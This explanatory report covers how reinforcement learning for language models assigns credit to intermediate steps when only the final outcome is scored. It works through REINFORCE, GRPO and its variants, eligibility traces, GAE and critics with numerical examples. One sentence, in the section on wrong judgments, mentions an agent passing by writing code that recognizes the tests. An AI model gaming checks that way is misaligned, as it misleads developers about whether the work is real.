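# Assigning credit to intermediate steps when only the final outcome is judged

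## Training many steps from one final reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader returns a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to teach mathematical reasoning, programming and tool use. In much of this training, the grader judges only the end result, by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on the finished program.

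Suppose a model works through an algebra problem in ten lines. The first nine are correct, but it drops a minus sign in the tenth, so the answer is wrong and the grader gives the whole solution 0. If other attempts at the problem scored higher, the usual training methods make all ten lines less likely, including the nine correct ones. Similarly, when a model makes a mistake but recovers and reaches the correct answer, training makes the mistake more likely too. The credit assignment problem is how to divide a final reward among the steps that led to it.

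### Steps, values and advantages

A *step* here is one unit of a model's output that can receive credit. It may be a token (a word or word fragment), a line of reasoning, or one turn of an agent, which is a model that uses tools and reads the results before continuing. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps from the prompt to the final result. The *policy* is the model itself, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next step a probability.

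An *outcome reward* is a single score for the end result, typically 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, while a *process reward* scores an intermediate step. The *return* is the sum of all rewards in a trajectory, so it equals the outcome reward when there are no others.

The *value* of a point in a trajectory is the expected return from that point on under the current policy. With rewards of 0 or 1, that is the policy's chance of success from that point. The *advantage* of a step is how much better it is than the policy's average step at the same point. Suppose the policy solves the algebra problem in 25% of its attempts, but in 90% of them when it starts from the nine correct lines. The value is 0.25 at the prompt, 0.9 after line nine, and 0 after the tenth line drops the sign and the answer is written. In a written solution, the only randomness comes from the model's own choices, so a step's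 advantage is the change in value it causes. The advantages of the nine correct lines add up to +0.65, and the advantage of the tenth is −0.9. The total is −0.25, which equals the final reward of 0 minus the value at the prompt.

A step's *credit* is the number by which training multiplies the update that makes the step more or less likely. The advantage would be a good choice, but the values inside a real trajectory have to be estimated, which takes computation and introduces errors. The simplest methods therefore use *equal credit*, which gives every step of a trajectory the same number, derived from the outcome reward. In the example, each line would get −0.25, the sum of the ten lines' different advantages. The nine sound lines would all get negative credit, although their advantages add up to a positive number.

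### The update rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule behind these methods and named it REINFORCE. In current notation, the change to the model after one trajectory is

Δθ = α · Σₜ cₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), with cₜ = R − b for every step t.

Here θ is the model's parameters and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of taking step aₜ given everything before it, sₜ. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The credit cₜ multiplies this direction. In Williams's rule, cₜ is the return R minus a number b called the baseline.

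The update uses the logarithm because the gradient of a log-probability equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. Dividing by the probability offsets the extra updates that likely steps receive because they are sampled more often. Williams proved that the average update, over all the trajectories the policy might produce, follows the gradient of the expected reward. The proof assumes one learning rate for all parameters and a baseline that does not depend on the sampled steps. It does not guarantee that training ends at the best policy. In simulations, the version for multi-step tasks was also especially slow, which Williams attributed to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

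R − b is the same for every step t, so it can move outside the sum over steps. Training can therefore add up the gradients while the trajectory is still running, and Williams pointed out that this takes only one running total per parameter. When the reward arrives, training multiplies the finished total by R − b. The total no longer separates the contributions of individual steps, so the reward can't weight some steps more than others.

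Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over those steps is the gradient of a constant, which is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by b. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) give this proof in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. A well-chosen baseline does, however, reduce the noise in individual updates. Williams's example is a unit with two possible outputs that both earn a positive reward, say 1 and 2. Without a baseline, whichever output comes up becomes more likely, so the unit can settle on the worse one if it happens to come up repeatedly. With a baseline of 1.5, the worse output gets credit of −0.5 and the better one +0.5, so every update makes the better output more likely.

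When rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline also makes training penalize failed trajectories. Without a baseline, a failed trajectory has credit 0 and doesn't change the model. Subtracting the baseline makes that credit negative, so even the nine sound lines of the algebra solution become less likely.

### One group in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of trajectories for one prompt, scores each, and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this mean from each trajectory's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean), and gives the result as credit to every token in that trajectory. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict value, but GRPO doesn't need one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath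 project.

Suppose four solutions receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct solution is 0.75 above it and the others are each 0.25 below. The squares of these distances average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, about 0.433. Every token of the correct solution therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and every token of the other three gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

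Suppose the ten-line algebra solution is one of the three failures, and another failure misread the question in its first line. GRPO assigns −0.58 to every token in both. Mishra and colleagues state as a theorem that, under an outcome reward, the credit GRPO assigns to a token depends on the trajectory and its group, not on the token's position. An irrelevant preamble in a successful solution therefore gets the same +1.73 as the deduction that solved the problem. The true advantages still differ from line to line, even though GRPO assigns every line the same credit.

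Steps that receive equal credit can still get updates of different sizes, for reasons unrelated to whether the steps were good. In the simplest units that Williams analyzed, the gradient for a chosen output is proportional to one minus its probability, so a choice the policy was already nearly certain to make shifts much less than an unlikely one. Solution length can also matter. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each solution before it averages over solutions, so a token in a 1,000-token solution counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token solution. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all tokens in the group together, which removes this difference.

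The size of the credit depends on how the other attempts went. If three of the four solutions had been right, every token in the failed one would have received −1.73 and every token in the successful ones +0.58. With two right and two wrong, the credits would be +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives more weight to prompts where nearly all attempts agree, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as one of the method's biases. If all four rewards are the same, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Some versions skip the division. In one that Mishra and colleagues analyze, the credits for one right solution and three wrong ones would be +0.75 and −0.25.

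### The same arrangement in an agent

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up. An agent reads a prompt, writes an output such as a search query or tool call, reads the environment's response, and continues this way until a last output ends the task. The final token of that last output receives the reward, and every earlier token receives zero. Either tokens or whole turns can be counted as steps. If every step gets equal credit, the choice doesn't change the REINFORCE update, because the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

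Length makes a large difference. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives these typical ranges:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Simulated household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
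| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

With equal credit, Zhang notes, one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, trained agents of this sort to fix faults in existing software, and allowed them up to 100 tool interactions per attempt during evaluation. Their GRPO baseline makes eight separate attempts at each task. A test suite passes or fails the finished patch, and all the tokens the agent generated in that attempt share the resulting credit, except that a malformed tool call gets a fixed credit of −5 whatever the outcome. Text that the agent only reads, such as the prompt and tool output, has no weight in the update. The baseline compares each attempt's reward only with those of the other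 seven. For the group of four above, that formula would give +1 to the success and −0.58 to each failure.

An outcome reward can reflect partial success. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) distinguishes a reward for passing every test from one equal to the fraction of tests passed, and calls the second "dense". The fraction gives more information about the result, but it is still a single number shared by every step of the trajectory. This report uses *dense reward* more narrowly, to mean a signal that gives different credit to different steps of one trajectory.

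### Minsky's statement of the problem

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, stated the credit assignment problem in 1961. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss after a vast number of internal decisions, and a learning program needs a way to share the credit among them. Minsky considered the simplest answer, giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. He thought that could work where the decisions were largely independent, but machines built that way were weak problem solvers.

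Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that wrote other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and when one succeeded, made each of its instructions more likely to appear again. It learned to solve a few extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this poor performance to rewarding instructions one by one, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together. He favored rewarding the completion of subgoals and training on problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

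GRPO gives each step the full number instead of a millionth of it, but it still credits all steps equally, and the learning rate can offset the constant factor. It has nevertheless done far better than Friedberg's program. In experiments by Liufu and colleagues, GRPO raised the share of software tasks that a small model solved on the first attempt from 27.9% to 38.9%. GRPO probably does better partly because it starts with a pretrained language model that already writes mostly sensible steps, whereas Friedberg's program began with random instructions. Williams's theorem also supports equal credit, but it holds only on average, and sampling noise can outweigh the average effect in a small group.

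### Wrong judgments and wrongly divided credit

Training from outcomes can go wrong in two ways. The final judgment may be mistaken, as when a test suite misses a bug or a grader rejects a correct answer because of its format. Training may also divide credit wrongly among the steps even when the judgment is right, as with the nine sound lines.

Liufu and colleagues' method lets an agent try again after a failed patch, with the failed patch and the test output in its prompt. If the first patch fails and the second passes, both verdicts are accurate, but crediting both attempts with the final success would reward a patch that the tests had rejected. The method instead rewards each attempt according to its own test result. All tokens within an attempt still receive the same credit.

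The rest of this discussion is about credit that is divided wrongly among steps, and it covers mistaken judgments of the outcome only where they interfere with assigning credit. Dividing credit more accurately cannot correct a wrong judgment. If an agent passes by writing code that recognizes the tests, a perfectly accurate method would give that code the most credit. Unsound steps can also earn credit, because advantage measures how much a step adds to the expected return, not whether the step is justified. An unjustified guess that tends to land on the right answer has a positive advantage, so training would reinforce it even with perfect credit.

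There are four kinds of evidence on how much all this matters. Mathematical analysis can establish what an update does on average, or what any method can recover from outcomes alone, but only under its stated assumptions. The size of an effect in an actual training run has to be measured. Training experiments compare how many problems a model solves after training with different ways of dividing credit. A gain is useful to know about, but it does not prove that the credit was accurate, because a new method often also changes the amount of computation or the stability of training.

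Task scores also miss faults that don't change the answer. Audits of successful outputs look for these faults by checking the steps behind correct answers. They can show how often faulty reasoning receives a reward of 1, but without a comparison from before training, they cannot show that the reward caused the faulty reasoning. The remaining experiments measure a *trait*, a property of outputs such as going along with a user's hint, during training that never scores it. With a suitable control run, they can show that rewarding success also reinforced the trait, at least for the models and tasks tested.

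## What equal credit gets right on average and wrong in a small sample

Averaged over all the trajectories a policy might produce, equal credit gives the same update as the true advantages would, because its errors cancel. In a single trajectory, though, it can penalize sound steps and reward useless ones. Mishra and colleagues call equal credit a "fundamental credit assignment failure", and Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *InT*.

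### Why the errors cancel

Let s be the prompt and all the steps up to some point in a trajectory. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the policy takes step a next, and let V(s) be the value at that point. The advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s).

Equal credit gives step a the number R − b. The return R varies with what happens afterwards, but its average is Q(s, a), so the average credit for a is Q(s, a) − b. Weighting each possible step by its probability gives the average update at this point:

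Σₐ π(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − b) · ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ (Q(s, a) − b) · ∇π(a | s).

The choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, so V(s) can replace b, and the bracket becomes the advantage. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that methods without a critic can therefore use the outcome reward in place of the advantage, which avoids estimating a value at every token. If no choice at this point affects the outcome, every advantage is zero, and so is the average update.

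A useless step can still have positive credit on average. After the nine correct lines of the algebra solution, the value is 0.9 and the baseline is 0.25, so the average credit is +0.65 whether the next line begins with "So" or "Thus". Favoring both options equally doesn't change their probabilities. Only the difference between a step's credit and that of its alternatives changes the policy, and for a useless step that difference averages zero.

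If the policy chooses between two options and picks the first with probability p, the average update to the first option's preference (the score from which the model computes p) simplifies to p(1 − p) · (Q₁ − Q₂). The difference Q₁ − Q₂ is the *contrast* between the options.

The same reasoning applies to the complaint about sound lines in a failed solution. If the policy continued from line nine a hundred times, about ninety continuations would succeed and each give the line +0.75. About ten, including the one with the dropped minus sign, would fail and each give it −0.25. The line's average credit would be +0.65.

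A language model almost never writes the same nine lines twice, so the errors have to cancel across different trajectories that contain similar steps and therefore adjust the same parameters. The proof covers the average update, but not how many trajectories it takes to get close to it.

### Conditions on the samples and the baseline

The derivation assumes that the baseline does not depend on the sampled step and that the samples come from the current policy. Common training methods depart from both assumptions.

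GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, which includes the reward of the trajectory being credited. Han and Hu show that including it only rescales the update. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, a baseline computed from the other three trajectories would be 0 for the success and 1/3 for each failure, giving credits of +1 and −1/3. The group mean gives +0.75 and −0.25, exactly three-quarters as much. For a group of G trajectories the factor is (G − 1)/G, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it.

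Samples from an outdated policy do more harm. Suppose the model chose evenly between two options when it generated its trajectories, and the choice had no effect on the outcome. The model has since moved to choosing the first option 80% of the time. The gradient for that preference is now +0.2 when the first option comes up and −0.8 when the second does. At the old frequencies these average −0.3 instead of zero, so the updates systematically change a preference that doesn't matter. The standard remedy is to multiply each step's gradient by its new probability divided by its old one. The ratios here are 1.6 and 0.4, which bring the average back to zero. Training programs often clip these ratios to reduce noise, but that brings back some of the bias. Clipping to the range 0.8 to 1.2 gives an average of −0.2. Han and Hu point out that even fresh samples can be slightly outdated, because the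 software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities from the same parameters.

Another distortion arises because GRPO gets no update from groups in which every reward is the same. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the mean reward in the remaining groups is too high on average for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, for example, groups of eight with at least one success and one failure have a mean reward of about 0.18. Even with this bias, a useless step's average update is still zero, because the step has no influence on which groups remain. Dropping the other groups can at most change the weight of one prompt relative to another, since they would have given every step zero credit anyway.

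### Three choices and eight trajectories

Suppose a task consists of three two-way choices, and the policy makes each by coin flip. Only the second choice affects the outcome. One of its options leads to success with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, so the true contrast is 0.6 for the second choice and 0 for the first and third. The average update to the preference is the contrast times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here. That gives 0.15 for the second choice and 0 for the others.

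Suppose that eight sampled trajectories split evenly at the first choice, with four taking each option. Each trajectory succeeds with probability 0.5 whichever option it took, so all 256 patterns of success and failure are equally likely. The update depends on the apparent contrast, which is the success rate in one set of four minus the rate in the other. The two sets have equally many successes in 70 patterns and differ by one in 112. In the remaining 74, or 29%, they differ by two or more, so the apparent contrast is at least 0.5 in size. The useless choice then gets an update of at least 0.125 in size, nearly as large as the 0.15 that the useful choice gets on average.

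The same noise affects the useful choice. When four of eight trajectories make that choice and four don't, the apparent contrast between the two groups is zero or has the wrong sign about 6% of the time.

Longer trajectories create more chances for such accidents. If a hundred irrelevant choices each split four and four, an average of 29 per group would show a false contrast of 0.5 or more. False contrasts shrink slowly as the sample grows. For N trajectories that split evenly, their standard deviation is 1/√N, which is about 0.35 for 8 trajectories, 0.09 for 128 and 0.035 for 800.

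False contrasts favor each option equally often, so they tend to cancel out over many updates. They may not cancel completely, and if a useless habit becomes common by chance, the reward does nothing to reverse it. A method that used the true advantages would give the first choice zero credit in every trajectory, not just on average. Since the average update is already right, the main benefit of dividing credit better is less noise.

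### How noise grows with the number of steps

The update for a trajectory is a sum with one term per step. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the gradients in this sum are uncorrelated, so the variance of the update grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, checked this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model. They had it answer one mathematics question 128 times and measured how far each answer's gradient lay from the average. In the layer they examined, the squared distance rose in proportion to the answer's length.

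Zhang's survey draws the stronger conclusion that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse for an agent with 100 turns than for single-turn reasoning. The only support it gives is the growth in variance, so the figure needs checking.

The variance of a 0-or-1 reward never exceeds 0.25, however long the trajectory is, and each step's average share of it shrinks as the number of steps grows. In a written solution, the reward minus the value at the prompt equals the sum of the steps' advantages. Each advantage averages zero given everything before it, so the advantages are uncorrelated and their average squares add up to the variance of the reward. With 100 steps, the average squared advantage is one hundredth of that variance. For an agent it is even smaller, because chance events in the environment account for part of the variance.

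Zhang's factor of 100 is thus right if the ratio compares squared quantities, or as a rough guide to how many more trajectories training needs. If the ratio compares the typical size of an advantage with the typical size of the noise, the factor is 10. The comparison also counts a whole reasoning solution as one step. By Zhang's own ranges, software repair is only about 3 to 50 times as long as competition mathematics when measured in tokens.

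The factor is also an average over steps, and a decisive step can do much better than the average. In the three-choice task, the reward's variance is 0.25. The second choice accounts for 0.09 of it, because its advantage is always +0.3 or −0.3, and luck after the choices accounts for the other 0.16. Adding 97 more irrelevant choices would not change the 0.09, but it would add noise to any parameters they share with the second choice.

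Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how this noise affects the number of samples needed for training. Their model labeled handwritten digits and received a reward immediately after each label, so the correct assignment of credit was obvious. They then changed the training to credit each reward to earlier labels as well, over a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256. In their analysis, the variance of the update has a fixed part from the task and a part from misassigned credit that grows roughly in proportion to h. A batch c times as large cancels a c-fold increase in variance, so the number of samples needed should rise linearly with h, with a positive intercept. The number needed for 99% training accuracy did follow such a line, though less closely at short horizons and for larger models. However, the digits were independent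 of one another, unlike the steps of a solution.

### Useless steps that spread without wrong credit

Sampling noise can make a useless step more common. A useless step can also become more common for three other reasons, none of which is an error in assigning credit.

A step that contains no information can still have a positive advantage if later steps depend on it. Suppose the policy usually follows the words "let me check" with a real check. Solutions with those words then succeed more often, and making the words more likely raises the success rate. Advantage depends on what the current policy will do next, so it would disappear if the model later learned to check its work without the words.

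The useless step may also share parameters with a useful one. An update with credit c for a useful step u changes the log-probability of another step w by approximately

α · c · ∇ log π(u) · ∇ log π(w),

where the last product is the dot product of the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, w becomes more likely even when its own credit is zero. A model rewarded for defining its variables in hard problems may, for example, start doing so in problems that need no variables. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, describe a related connection within a single trajectory. A later token's probability depends, through the attention mechanism, on the model's internal computations at earlier tokens, so training on the later token changes those computations too. They argue that this helps explain why methods without a critic work as well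 as they do, though their proof approximates the choice of discrete tokens by a continuous process. Side effects of this kind come from how the model generalizes, and perfectly accurate credit would not prevent them.

Finally, a step may become more common because it accompanies a useful step that is becoming more common. Suppose a policy solves equations by factoring half the time, and writes "Therefore" afterwards in 80% of those solutions and 20% of the rest, or 50% overall. If training raises the share of factoring to 90%, the word will appear in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of solutions, although the policy is no more likely than before to write it after either method. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its covariance with success, describes this kind of change.

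The first and last cases differ in the order of the steps. A phrase that comes before a useful step and makes it more likely has a positive advantage. If the phrase only follows the useful step, its advantage is zero, but it still becomes more common along with that step.

### What GRPO's normalizations change

The derivation above leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation and the original version's division by solution length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that both divisions bias the update and proposed a version without them, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

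Dividing by length favors long wrong answers. Suppose a solution has already gone wrong beyond repair. The outcome is the same whether the model stops at 100 tokens or continues to 1,000, but the longer version gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so training shifts the policy toward continuing. A useless step then gets a nonzero update on average, and more samples cannot remove this credit error. In correct solutions, the bias favors shorter answers instead.

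Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Developers had often taken growing length as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work, but this experiment shows that the formula can cause part of that growth. All five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization that the researchers examined also divided by length, so the problem extends beyond GRPO.

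Dr. GRPO's effect on accuracy appears small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports runs of 80 training steps with a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for a single standard run. The average gain is smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. A useless step still averages zero credit, because the standard deviation depends only on the rewards. In a group of eight with one success, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the division makes the credit nearly three times as large. With four successes, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the credit only doubles. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026),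 training with large groups maximizes exactly 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p, so gains count for more when p is near 0 or 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of prompts that are almost decided, but evenly split prompts still get more total credit. Ignoring signs, the credits of all eight trajectories add up to 5.3 in a group with one success and 8 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division lowers the ratio between them from about 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates this bias when it concludes that the formula gives the most weight to almost decided prompts and very little to evenly split ones.

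Removing the division by length also has a drawback. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) raises the opposite objection, that averaging over all tokens together lets long wrong answers dominate the update. This adds noise but doesn't bias the update in favor of any step, since the correct sum has more terms for a longer answer. By He and colleagues' calculation, the original GRPO has less noise relative to the size of its update than Dr. GRPO.

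VL Norm, the method He and colleagues propose, gives longer answers less weight but keeps the total weight in each group constant. Adding it to another GRPO variant cut the number of steps needed to reach the same accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 1,000 to 375. They call the method unbiased, but their proof assumes that the average gradient is the same for answers of every length. That assumption fails when long answers are more often wrong, the situation that concerned Liu and colleagues. Within a group, the strongest form of VL Norm weights long and short answers in the same proportions as GRPO, so it should keep GRPO's leniency toward long wrong answers.

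### Four kinds of wrongly credited step

Failed trajectories probably contain many sound steps. *InT* used a language model to locate the first mistake in failed solutions to mathematics problems, and more than 60% of first mistakes came after the fiftieth step. On a set of olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of groups had no successes at the start of training, so even their sound steps received neither positive nor negative credit.

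The credit a step gets in one trajectory can differ from the credit it gets on average. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and an error lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. The error gets +0.5 in the 30% of cases where the model recovers and −0.5 in the other 70%. The average is −0.2, so training discourages the error overall but reinforces it in every solution that recovers. A guess among four answers succeeds a quarter of the time. Its advantage is +0.15 if the policy otherwise succeeds rarely and the value at that point is 0.1, and −0.35 if the value is 0.6.

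The table gives the average for fresh samples and no division by length.

| Step | Equal credit in one trajectory | Average update over many trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler, such as restating the question | Positive in a success, negative in a failure | Zero, unless later steps depend on it |
| An error that the model later corrects | Positive, like the correction | Negative if the error lowers the chance of success |
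| A lucky guess | Positive | Positive if guessing beats the policy's average step at that point, otherwise zero or negative |
| A sound step in a failed trajectory | Negative, like the mistake that caused the failure | Positive if the step raises the chance of success |

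## Eligibility traces and learned value estimates

When every step gets equal credit for the final outcome, a step's credit is noisy because it depends on everything the model does afterwards. Measuring how much each step changed the chance of success could allow credit to be assigned sooner and with less noise. Two long-established techniques are meant to estimate this change. Temporal-difference learning trains a critic to predict the value at every point of a trajectory, and eligibility traces pass each correction to the critic's predictions back to earlier steps.

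### Temporal-difference errors

When a step takes the model from point sₜ to point sₜ₊₁ and earns reward rₜ, the critic's prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

V is now the critic's prediction of the value. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training commonly uses γ = 1, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes, and so do the examples below. In the algebra solution, an accurate critic would predict 0.9 after line nine. The tenth line ends the solution, so the value after it is 0. Its reward is also 0, so its prediction error is 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, the same as its advantage.

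The critic learns by moving V(sₜ) a little toward rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). This is called bootstrapping because the critic learns partly from its own next prediction, so it doesn't have to wait for the final reward. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) tested this on a random walk across five positions, with an outcome of 0 at one end and 1 at the other. With training sets of only ten walks, bootstrapping predictors estimated the chance of an outcome of 1 more accurately than a predictor that learned only from final outcomes.

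### Eligibility traces

By itself, a prediction error corrects only the latest prediction. If a critic starts out knowing nothing about a 100-step task, the first success changes its prediction just before the last step, the next success can change the one before that, and so on, a delay that motivated the return-decomposition method RUDDER. An eligibility trace speeds this up. Every point s has a trace e(s), which starts at zero. At each step, the training program

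1. multiplies all traces by γλ, where λ is a decay between 0 and 1;
2. adds 1 to the trace of the current point;
3. computes the prediction error δ;
4. changes every prediction V(s) by α · δ · e(s).

With a decay of 0.9, the current point has a trace of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81.

The idea of eligibility traces comes from A. Harry Klopf, who proposed in 1972 that a synapse becomes eligible for change when it helps a neuron fire, and that a reward or punishment can still modify it for a short time afterwards. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, used traces in a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track. One component chose which way to push the cart, and another, the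 critic, learned to predict failure. The critic's prediction errors trained both components through fading traces. This design is now called an actor-critic.

Adding 1 at every visit gives an *accumulating* trace. Suppose an agent has a trace for each command, tries a wrong command twice, and then succeeds with the right one. With a decay of 0.9, the wrong command's trace is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71 and the right command's is 1, so the wrong command gets more credit for the success. Singh and Sutton (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces*, proposed resetting the trace to 1 at each visit instead. With this *replacing* trace, the wrong command ends at 0.9, below the right command's 1. The distinction matters less for a language model, because the text keeps growing, so the model never returns to exactly the same point.

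The program can also use traces to train a policy. It keeps one trace per parameter, and in the second step it adds the gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) instead of 1. Williams's running total of gradients is a trace of this kind with a decay of 1, so it never fades.

### When the decisive step came early

Using a decay below 1 amounts to assuming that recent steps deserve more credit for a prediction error. With no discounting and a decay of 0.95, a step 100 places before an error at the end gets a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

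Suppose an agent takes 101 steps to repair a program, and only the first step matters. The agent is equally likely to open the right file, which leads to success 90% of the time, or the wrong one, which leads to success 10% of the time. An untrained critic predicts a 0.5 chance of success at every step. When the agent succeeds, the prediction error is zero at every step except the last, where it is +0.5. The last step therefore gets credit of +0.5, even if it is only a closing remark. If credit shrinks by 5% with each step back, the step ten earlier gets +0.30 and the first step gets +0.003.

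The closing remark's credit averages out, as it would if every step got equal credit. But the trace shrinks the difference between the two files from its true value of 0.8 to about 0.005. The policy therefore learns the decisive choice at less than a hundredth of the proper speed, while its last few steps get most of the noise.

Recency distorts credit only to the extent that the critic is wrong. An accurate critic's prediction would jump from 0.5 to 0.9 as soon as the agent opened the right file, and that step would get +0.4 however far it was from the end.

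### Generalized advantage estimation

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually computes credit with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) developed GAE in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* to teach simulated robots to run and stand up.

The prediction error δₜ is one estimate of a step's advantage. Adding up k successive errors gives another, since the predictions in between cancel:

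δₜ + … + δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₖ₋₁) + V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ).

GAE averages the estimates for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. The error δₜ₊ₗ appears in every estimate with k greater than l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The average is therefore

Âₜ = δₜ + λ · δₜ₊₁ + λ² · δₜ₊₂ + …

A decaying eligibility trace assigns the same credit as generalized advantage estimation (GAE), provided the parameters stay fixed during the trajectory. The trace distributes each error to earlier steps as it occurs, whereas GAE adds up the errors after the trajectory ends.

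With a decay of 0, a step's credit is just its own prediction error. With a decay of 1, the later predictions cancel, leaving a credit of R − V(sₜ). If the critic also predicts the same number b everywhere, every step gets the same credit, R − b. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes GRPO as GAE with a decay of 1 and a shared baseline.

The decay trades bias against variance. With a decay of 1, the critic only supplies a baseline, so its mistakes can't bias the update, but luck in later steps adds noise. A decay of 0 removes that noise but lets the critic's mistakes bias the update. Suppose the true value is 0.5 whether or not a solution contains the word "clearly", but the critic predicts 0.6 after that word. With a decay of 0, the word gets 0.1 more credit than its alternatives every time, and the policy learns to use it. Equal credit doesn't make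 this error on average. If the critic keeps overrating the solution for another 100 tokens, a decay of 0.95 barely reduces the bias, to 0.1 × (1 − 0.006). Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because no number of samples removes it.

A high decay also reintroduces noise, even when the critic is perfect. Suppose each line of the algebra solution is one step, line nine raised the value from 0.8 to 0.9, and line ten dropped the sign, which lowered the value to 0. Line nine gets +0.1 with a decay of 0. With a decay of 0.95 it gets 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = −0.755, close to the −0.8 it gets with a decay of 1.

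### How well critics judge partial solutions

In language-model training, the critic is usually a copy of the model with an output layer that gives one number per token. According to *Hista and Numca* (2026), three popular training libraries train the critic by moving each prediction toward the old prediction plus the step's estimated advantage. With a decay of 0.95, little of the final reward reaches the targets for early tokens, so the critic learns the values of those tokens almost entirely from its own predictions at later tokens.

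*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for leaving the critic out of GRPO. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. The reward also usually comes only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) confirmed the second concern in *VinePPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with PPO and estimated true values by sampling 256 continuations from each point. They then checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps. For most of the training run, it did little better than chance. Its errors were also larger later in the solution, possibly because early steps resemble the training data more closely.

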